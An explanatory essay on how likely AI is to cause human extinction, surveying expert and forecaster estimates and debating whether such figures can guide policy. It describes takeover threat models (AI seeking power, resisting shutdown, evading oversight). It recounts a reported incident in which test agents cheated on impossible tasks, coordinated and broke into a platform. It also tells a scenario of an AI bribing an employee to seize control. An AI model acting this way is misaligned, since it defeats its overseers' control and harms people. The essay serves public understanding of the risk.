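# Low-probability catastrophic AI risk: how a small chance of human extinction should shape action now, and how careful development lowers it

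## What is claimed when AI is said to carry a small chance of human extinction?

Some of the people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could one day kill every human being. Many of them think it probably will not, but that the chance is high enough to matter and depends on how people build AI.

The concern is mostly about AI systems that do not exist yet. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems could not make humanity lose control, as Scribner reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). *The Problem* (2024), a position statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says the leading companies openly aim to build AI that can do anything a human can do. A more advanced stage would be superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

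The claim reached a wide public on May 30, 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability, so it could be signed both by people who put the chance at one in a thousand and by people who thought extinction more likely than not.

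The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, gave up mathematical research for AI safety and founded an institute to draw other mathematicians into the field. His colleague Timothy Gowers joined its advisory panel. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Gowers explained that he joined because he did not know how much he ought to worry, and the stakes were too high to leave the question unresolved.

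*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that superintelligence is only a matter of time and that nobody can be confident it is more than a decade away, so a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years. One reader, replying to *The basic argument for AI safety*, objected that superintelligence is very unlikely to arrive in any given decade. That would be a fair starting point for someone who knew nothing about the decade, but it carries less weight when the richest technology companies are trying to build superintelligence.

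### Three outcomes under one name

People in the industry call their personal estimate p(doom), short for the probability of doom. As Scribner points out, some of them mean literal extinction by it, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Three terms keep these apart:

- *Extinction* is the death of every human being.
- A *global catastrophe* is an event or period in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts of deaths on this scale, both from any cause and directly from AI.
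- An *existential catastrophe* is either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

The last two overlap, but neither contains the other. A pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity and then burned out would be a global catastrophe and nothing more. If AI systems took permanent control of the world and left nearly everyone alive, that would be an existential catastrophe with hardly any deaths. So one person can honestly give three different figures. Suppose she divides the future like this (the numbers are invented):

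| What happens because of AI, by 2100 | Her probability | Extinction | Global catastrophe | Existential catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone dies within a few years | 1% | yes | yes | yes |
| AI takes permanent control and kills a third of humanity | 2% | no | yes | yes |
| AI takes permanent control and kills few people | 3% | no | no | yes |
| A pandemic or war kills a fifth, and humanity recovers | 4% | no | yes | no |
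| None of these | 90% | no | no | no |
| **Her figure** | | **1%** | **7%** | **6%** |

A journalist who asked her for "the chance of doom" could print any of the three.

AI takeover and human extinction are different outcomes. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill a large share of humanity, but that literal extinction seems unlikely even then. Some writers use phrases that blur the distinction. Benthall (2026) takes one from an AI researcher as his title, *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, and asks what could possibly be similarly bad. The usual answer is permanent loss of control. People who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether a comfortable life under AI rule is comparable to death, because that is a value judgment.

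### What a figure has to specify

The first thing to check in a claim about AI risk is which outcome it describes, because the threshold for "catastrophic" can be far below extinction. In a 2026 survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, an outcome was catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. By comparison, a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people.

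An extinction probability also needs a time period. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's rule that holding forecasters accountable requires tying their forecasts to something objective and setting a deadline. Deadlines are easily misreported. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him correctly but a few lines later gave the same figure as the chance "by 2030". The Irish Times used the same date in its headline, *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). If the risk were constant over time, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030.

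Many estimates of extinction risk assume that someone builds human-level AI. Someone who thinks there is a 4% chance of extinction if human-level AI arrives by 2050, and a 50% chance that it arrives by then, should put the overall risk at 2%, leaving aside any danger from weaker systems. The two figures are consistent, because the 4% applies only if human-level AI arrives, while the 2% includes the chance that it doesn't.

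Finally, anyone who gives a figure should say whether it assumes future precautions. The Queensland and MIT researchers asked for estimates both ways. If nobody acts over the next five years, the experts thought 18 of 24 listed risks were more than 10% likely to end in catastrophe, for which the survey set a low bar. The researchers still singled out five risks when the estimates assumed pragmatic mitigations. People most often fail to say whether they are assuming precautions, and this can make an argument circular. If someone says "only 2%" because she expects governments and companies to work hard on the problem, her estimate gives them no reason to stop.

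### Subjective probability and expected value

These percentages are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person believes something. They cannot be frequencies, because there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction.

Suppose 10,000 people live below a dam that has never failed. An engineer inspects it and puts the chance of a collapse this year at 1%. She means that a collapse seems to her about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of 100. If a collapse would kill everyone below, the expected number of deaths is each possible toll multiplied by its probability, added up:

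0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 100

A repair that lowers the chance of the dam failing to 0.5% saves 50 lives in expectation. The dam would most likely have stood without the repair, and nobody will be able to identify anyone it saved.

Gowers makes the same calculation for humanity. He writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. He means a tenth of a percentage point, for instance from 1% to 0.9%. Cutting a 1% risk by 0.1% of itself, to 0.999%, would save only about 80,000 lives in expectation.

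The engineer can at least study other dams that have failed. Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" for AI and added, as Harford quotes him, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

### Misuse

One risk is that people deliberately use AI to cause a disaster. The standard example is a biological weapon. Making one takes rare expertise, and few of the people who have it want to kill on a vast scale. An AI system that could plan the work, correct mistakes and explain each step would make more people able to attempt an attack, even if no more people wanted to. AI could likewise make more people able to carry out cyberattacks on power, water and hospitals.

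Benthall reasonably objects that in this scenario the virus kills people, and AI only makes it easier to create. If such a virus is possible at all, he argues, someone may invent it a little later without AI, so anyone who takes the danger seriously should press for better public health institutions and for laws that deter people from making such viruses. He is right that those defenses matter. But the delay he treats as minor could give people time to build them, and a weapon that only a few state laboratories can make is much less dangerous than one that thousands of individuals can make.

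Some critics of the 2023 statement think human intentions are the main issue. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Their argument fits misuse well, but fits less well when nobody controls the technology.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The concern starts from the fact that developers train these systems rather than write their behavior line by line. During training, the system produces answers or actions, a scoring process rates them, and highly rated behavior becomes more likely. This produces a system that is good at earning high ratings. The problem of alignment is getting it to also pursue what its developers and users intend. A system can look aligned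 in every test and still behave differently in a situation the tests never covered.

People who think a system with slightly wrong aims would be dangerous usually argue that control over resources helps with almost any aim. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Making everything a red cube would satisfy both, but each still has a reason to take control of anything that could affect the result. A capable system with a strong enough aim would have a similar reason to prevent people from switching it off. It might harm people on purpose because they stood in its way, or only as a side effect, which the software engineer Sean Goedecke compares to paving over an anthill to build a road.

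Arepo (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* that this argument's central idea predates any evidence to test it on and is defined too vaguely to predict much. The objection is strongest against the view that takeover is nearly certain, since giving it a few percent chance requires only that some capable systems might behave this way. To take over, such a system would also need abilities that current ones lack. Scribner lists much better long-term planning, concealment, evasion of oversight, access to real-world systems and resistance to shutdown.

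### The objection that AI has no wants

Many people reject all this at the outset because, they say, AI is a program with no desires and so cannot want to kill anyone. Gowers made this argument himself in a conversation recorded in January 2025. He now calls it a "layer-1" argument, meaning one that comes to mind first and already has well-known replies.

His reply depends on what he means by "want". Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means* quotes him as using the word for outward behavior that "it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", not for a felt urge. People use the word this way when they say a cat scratching at a door wants to come in, which they can say without knowing what the cat feels.

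Gowers's evidence includes an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The test's designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible. Training had made the agents very persistent, so those with impossible tasks kept looking for a way to cheat, and about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised board. The episode became known as the Hugging Face incident, after the AI platform that the agents broke into.

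Not everyone accepts the conclusion. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers his own question with "nothing much". Still, the incident makes it hard to maintain that software cannot pursue an aim in ways its makers did not intend. Those agents were after a test result, and a test result is a long way from murder. Cheung sets out the rest of Gowers's reasoning as a chain:

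P(extinction) = P(AI has wants) × P(it wants to kill us, given that it has wants) × P(it is able to, given both)

Gowers puts the first factor at "basically 100%". The main disagreement is about the other two. If someone gave each of them 10%, the product of all three would be 1%. The chain covers only deliberate killing by AI, so a full estimate would also have to add misuse and the anthill case.

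### Critch and Tsimerman's five categories

People who hear about extinction from AI often ask how it would happen. To answer them, Jacob Tsimerman and the AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which sorts every such event by who, if anyone, intended to kill, and tells one story for each category.

| Who intends to kill | The story |
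| --- | --- |
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and come to dominate work, trade and politics. Solar panels for machines pay better than farmland, and most people starve. |
| States | Countries give drone fleets fixed rules for retaliation. Each border violation triggers a larger one, and leaders who try to back down look weak. |
| Institutions | Robotics companies end up at war with governments. One company releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine as a bargaining chip. |
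| Individuals | A small group rehearses the murder of humanity in simulated worlds until the plan works. |
| AI itself | A social media system gets hold of a more capable AI by bribing and frightening an employee. The two seize the internet and many robots, and a war follows. Later they use the living world, people included, as raw material. |

The list is exhaustive because either somebody intended to kill or nobody did, and an intention has to belong to someone or something. Where a story fits several categories, Critch and Tsimerman assign it to the first one that fits. They count an event as intentional even if the killers meant to destroy only an enemy and the deaths spread to everyone else. They go slightly beyond strict extinction by including the killing of *almost* all humans, but they leave out a slow decline through falling births.

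The middle three categories mostly follow the misuse route, and the last follows the loss-of-control route. The drone war follows both, because people start it on purpose and then cannot stop it. The first story fits neither route neatly, because no system goes rogue and no one intends harm. Instead, people give up their position through a series of steps that each look reasonable. A safety program that looked only for terrorists and rogue AI would miss this.

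The classification gives no probabilities, and people should not raise their estimates of the risk because a story is vivid. Each detail added to a story makes it less likely than the category it belongs to.

### How small is "small"?

From here on, "a small chance" means roughly 0.1% to 10%. The 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, combined with a 10% chance that it would kill everyone, is enough to reach the bottom of that range. The blog post *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and about an 8% chance that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Both figures include disempowerment without extinction, so the post's figure for extinction alone would be lower.

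Some people put the chance at effectively zero. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball regards AI destroying humanity as a story that the industry has imposed on the public. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, calls any figure a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, though he does not go quite as far as zero.

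Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI are at the other end, and the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also their thesis. MIRI's researchers expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, but they also hold in *The Problem* that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert it. Because their claim is conditional, they could still expect humanity to survive if they expected governments to step in.

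The three positions differ on whether careful development can prevent extinction. If the chance is zero, extra care offers no protection against it, though it may be worthwhile for other reasons. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, no care that developers can now take would be enough, and the only safe choice is not to build superhuman AI. Careful development can decide the outcome only if the risk is real and depends on how people build AI.

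## How large do experts and forecasters think the chance is?

In the most careful surveys, experts and forecasters put the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity this century at roughly 2% to 12%. Their figures for extinction are several times lower. People who work on AI safety give much higher figures.

The newest evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. The panel's founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), reports 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute also surveys about 60 superforecasters, who predicted events unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

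Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked how likely AI is to directly cause a global catastrophe in two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI by then matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert (half gave a higher figure, half a lower one) put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 with slow progress, and at 1%, 5% and 10% with rapid progress.

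To get a single figure from these, a reader has to decide how likely each scenario is. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a one-in-four chance, and treats everything else as slow, gets this for 2100:

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

There is some reason to give the rapid scenario more weight than the panel may have given it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a forecast from the previous survey of the longest software task that an AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median expert predicted a task that takes a skilled person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before that survey had closed. This is only one benchmark, but progress on it was well ahead of the experts' forecast.

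Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into acting.

Most superforecasters and experts think a smaller disaster is likely. The institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters have tended to give lower figures than experts for extinction but gave a higher one here, so their doubts seem to be about how severe a disaster would be.

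### Extinction in the 2022 tournament

The panel's figures are for global catastrophe, not extinction. The most careful forecasts of extinction come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Its 169 participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win money for persuading others. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, so the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

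Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Participants counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. For a global catastrophe caused by AI, the median estimates were 2.13% and 12%, respectively. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2030 at one in a million.

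The AI experts thought that roughly one in four AI catastrophes would end in extinction, and the superforecasters thought roughly one in six would. If the experts on the 2026 panel assumed the one-in-four ratio, their 2% and 10% estimates would correspond to extinction risks of roughly 0.5% and 2.5%, but this is a guess about what they would have answered.

The superforecasters' figure was low partly because they doubted that very capable AI would arrive in time. In a follow-up survey, the median estimate among 78 of them was a 0.225% chance of extinction by 2100. When the institute told them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can fully replace human labor, arrives by 2070, their median rose to 1%. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. By spring 2026, the superforecasters on the newer panel gave AGI, defined more narrowly to exclude physical work, an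 80% chance of arriving before 2100, most likely around 2047. Superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk today may therefore be closer to 1% than to 0.38%, unless they have also changed their minds about how dangerous AGI would be.

The experts and superforecasters differed in more than their knowledge of AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that their general outlook influenced their forecasts. About 42% of the experts, from all fields, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that took up extinction risk early, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been the ones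 who took the subject most seriously. The 3% figure comes from 29 AI experts.

The institute also surveyed the public and found that answers depended heavily on the format of the question. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about one in 15 million when they answered in odds. A member of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be smaller among tournament participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That sounds right, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would matter for a figure like 0.38%.

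The monthly panel is the closest thing to a newer edition of the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored 38 of the tournament's short-term questions and found the two groups about equally accurate (*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

### Surveys of AI researchers

The figure that journalists quote most often, 5%, comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in fall 2023. The survey drew answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal during the previous year (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One question was how likely future AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The 1,321 answers to it had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk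 Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

The mean is higher than the median because some researchers gave very high figures. If nine people answer 5% and one answers 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart write that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, there were four versions, and the median was 5% on three of them and 10% on the other. One version asked only about the next 100 years, and its median was no lower than that of the version with no time limit. Perhaps respondents thought that any such disaster would come within a century, but it seems at least as likely that they did not think much about the period.

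Some researchers objected to the survey itself, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many questions took the perspective of people already worried about extinction, and he doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 invited researchers took part. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the median for the whole field would be lower than 5%. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think the risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask.

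A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and reached a different conclusion. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam sums it up as "our survey suggests not". The two surveys may conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% when asked for a number and still name misinformation or job losses when asked what worries her.

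AI Impacts has since run another edition of its survey. Globaia's *How It Could Go* gives the median as 10%, from 1,580 researchers who answered in December 2024, and describes this as a doubling. Since one of the 2023 questions had already produced a median of 10%, the comparison is meaningful only if both figures come from questions with the same wording. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

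Language models produce similar estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the responses of 241 models from 33 developers to the 2023 question. The models learned from human writing, including a good deal about these surveys, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

Polls of the public are harder to compare with these estimates because they usually offer words instead of numbers. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 American adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Yet the median member of the public on the 2026 panel gave only a 35% chance to an AI accident or attack that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The samples were different, but the likelier explanation for the gap is that people who choose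 "somewhat likely" from a list do not mean "more than 50%".

### People who work on AI safety

In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on extinction risk, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

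The organizers had invited leaders and prominent thinkers from the field, and few people lead a field devoted to a danger they think is negligible. One critic said that the organizers had also chosen guests partly for sharing a particular set of views, which left out much of the range of opinion even within AI safety. The 25% figure is good evidence of how worried this group is, but it is weaker evidence about the risk itself than the respondents' expertise might suggest, because their opinion of the risk is part of why they were invited. Audiences are also selected partly by their views. People who came to a public event about AI risk at Harvard University gave a median of around 50% before it began, on a slightly altered version of the question that AI researchers had answered with 5%.

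The summit's question also combined extinction with permanent disempowerment. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

Figures from well-known individuals are even harder to compare. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, which is higher than the tournament's AI experts' estimate for a period of nearly eighty years. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of extinction at about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Axios quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as giving a 25% chance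 that things go "really, really badly", which could mean many things short of extinction.

Most of these people have not shown how they reached their numbers. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did, in an estimate that Hadshar sets beside the tournament's results. He broke the path to disaster by 2070 into steps and gave each one a probability, assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically: 65%.
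- People have strong incentives to build and use them: 80%.
- Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that merely look good enough to use: 40%.
- Some systems in use do seek power, and cause something like a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.

Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about 14%. Carlsmith put the overall chance that all this happens and leads to an existential catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. Anyone who disagrees with one of his estimates can change it and recalculate. Halving the probability of the third step, for example, halves the result.

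The table collects the main figures. Group figures are medians, and a dash means that nobody specified a period or condition.

| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Condition | Sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | Global catastrophe | By 2100 | Slow AI progress to 2030 | Expert panel, 2026 |
| 10% | Global catastrophe | By 2100 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 | Expert panel, 2026 |
| 2.13% | Global catastrophe | By 2100 | – | 88 superforecasters, 2022 |
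| 12% | Global catastrophe | By 2100 | – | 30 AI experts, 2022 |
| 0.38% | Extinction | By 2100 | – | 88 superforecasters, 2022 |
| 3% | Extinction | By 2100 | – | 29 AI experts, 2022 |
| 1% | Extinction | By 2100 | AGI by 2070 | 78 superforecasters, 2022 |
| 6% | Extinction | By 2100 | AGI by 2070 | 23 AI experts, 2022 |
| 5% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | – | – | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 |
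| 25% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | – | 59 leaders in AI safety, 2026 |
| 5% | Existential catastrophe | By 2070 | – | Carlsmith |
| Over 10% | Extinction | Within a decade | – | Hubinger, 2026 |
| About 50% | Extinction | – | – | Irving |
| 70% | Extinction | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | Williams, 2026 |

### Why low and high estimators disagree

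In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were skeptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned, and asked them to work out why they disagreed. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism community.

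The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was narrower than usual, covering only extinction or a collapse so deep that the population or the economy stays tiny for a million years. A future in which AI rules over billions of living people did not count.

The project lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued in writing and on video calls, and learned to summarize each other's arguments well, but hardly anyone changed their forecast much. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, and many participants did not attribute the change to the project's arguments.

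The disagreement was not about whether powerful AI is coming. Both groups gave a chance of about 90% that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would follow:

- The concerned group expected AI to go far beyond human ability in every relevant field much sooner. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, they gave a median date of 2045. The skeptics gave 2450.
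- The concerned group thought AI systems would more often develop goals that could lead to human extinction.
- The skeptics thought that killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI. Skeptical teams in the 2022 tournament had pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to pay the cost of hunting them down. Other forecasters answered that an AI might need to succeed only once.
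- The skeptics had more confidence that society would respond to the danger in time.

When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, most of the gap between the two groups disappeared. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. Many skeptics also considered their own low figures for this century worryingly high.

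These disagreements reflected different ideas about what normally happens. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that many large mammals went extinct on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics wanted to see dangerous behavior in real systems.

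The participants then looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant. The concerned group's other top questions were mostly about progress in alignment, while the skeptics' top questions were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways.

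Neither group thought they could learn much about the risk from AI's near-term economic effects or from progress in many of its abilities, so even the very fast progress since 2023 may not have changed many minds. The Hugging Face incident is closer to the evidence the skeptics wanted, because it involved real systems.

One reader of the institute's summary wrote that if a long argument cannot persuade intelligent people with a good record of prediction, that is strong evidence against the argument, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This deserves some weight. But superforecasters earned their record mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within about two years. The concerned group was predicting a break with the past, and past cases are weak evidence against that.

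The participants gave a good deal of weight to other people's opinions. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk.

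## Are the estimates good enough to act on?

The estimates are good enough for some decisions and too rough for others. A cheap precaution can be worthwhile at any estimate in the usual range, while a decades-long ban on advanced AI might make sense at a 10% risk but not at 0.1%. Some critics think governments should ignore the estimates altogether.

The most detailed case for governments to ignore the estimates is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University. They accept that companies and researchers may find forecasts useful. But they argue that a government owes people reasons when it restricts their freedom, and that a number nobody can justify is not a reason. For example, if a government stopped companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, many people would lose something they value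 because of a speculative danger.

### Frequencies, theories and judgment

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic only by appealing to past frequencies, a reliable theory, or her own judgment. They think all three fail for AI.

A car insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, a group that forecasters call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment and might change the insurer's estimate by 20%, which is still good enough for setting premiums. To estimate the risk from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps anyone judge whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

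With a good theory, researchers can estimate the risk of a disaster nobody has observed, such as an asteroid ending a civilization. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to how often large ones happen. They also use data from nuclear tests to help work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and ruin harvests. These methods work because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event, whereas the danger from AI depends on technical progress and on what governments do. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI needs by comparing it to the brain. Even if they are right, their estimates don't show whether people could control such a system.

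The only remaining basis for the estimates is judgment. Each probability in Carlsmith's chain is a judgment, even though the chain may look like a theory. Such judgments differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the published graph. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found much the same speculation about superintelligence that anyone might offer.

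Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the figures are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They also blame a common scoring rule, the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. A forecaster unsure whether a risk is tiny or moderate therefore has a reason to report the higher figure. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to aim too low, but leave these out because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. Anyone estimating the risk has to consider errors in both directions, though that rule may be fair in a political debate.

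The argument reached a wider audience in September 2026, when Shendruk used it to answer Hubinger's figure of more than 10%. She called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and contrasted it with weather forecasts and plane-crash statistics, which draw on long records. She wrote that when a famous expert gives a figure, readers are trusting the expert's reputation rather than a method. She also thought that the average of many baseless numbers is also baseless.

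### What forecasting records show

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that when nobody can check the reasoning behind a forecast of a small risk, the forecaster's record is little reason to trust it. In the experiment, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event. A second forecaster does too, but never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scores better on the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion on the Brier score, another common rule.

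These numbers are so large because the two forecasters disagree about only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. A test of only one-in-a-million events would distinguish them much faster. If none of 300 such events happened, the results would fit the better forecaster's figures about 20 times as well as the other's, since 1 ÷ 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 20. Researchers could therefore find out whether a forecaster habitually exaggerates rare risks, but not whether she is exaggerating the risk from AI, because skill at judging one kind of rare event may not carry over to another.

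The first results from the 2022 tournament are the best evidence so far on whether accurate forecasters favor high or low estimates of extinction. They were published in September 2025, when 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI systems reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when they did so. Across this and three other measures of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

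By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about carbon capture.

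Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

The results count against Shendruk's objection to averaging, at least for short-term questions, because the group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. Combining forecasts cancels out some of the mistakes that differ from person to person, but not mistakes that everyone shares. Nobody knows which kind dominates in forecasts of extinction.

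Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of extinction or any other long-term risk the institute examined. The superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, but they may still be right about how likely it is to kill everyone. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and generalists did not change each other's views much in four months of discussion. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

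### Deciding without a reliable number

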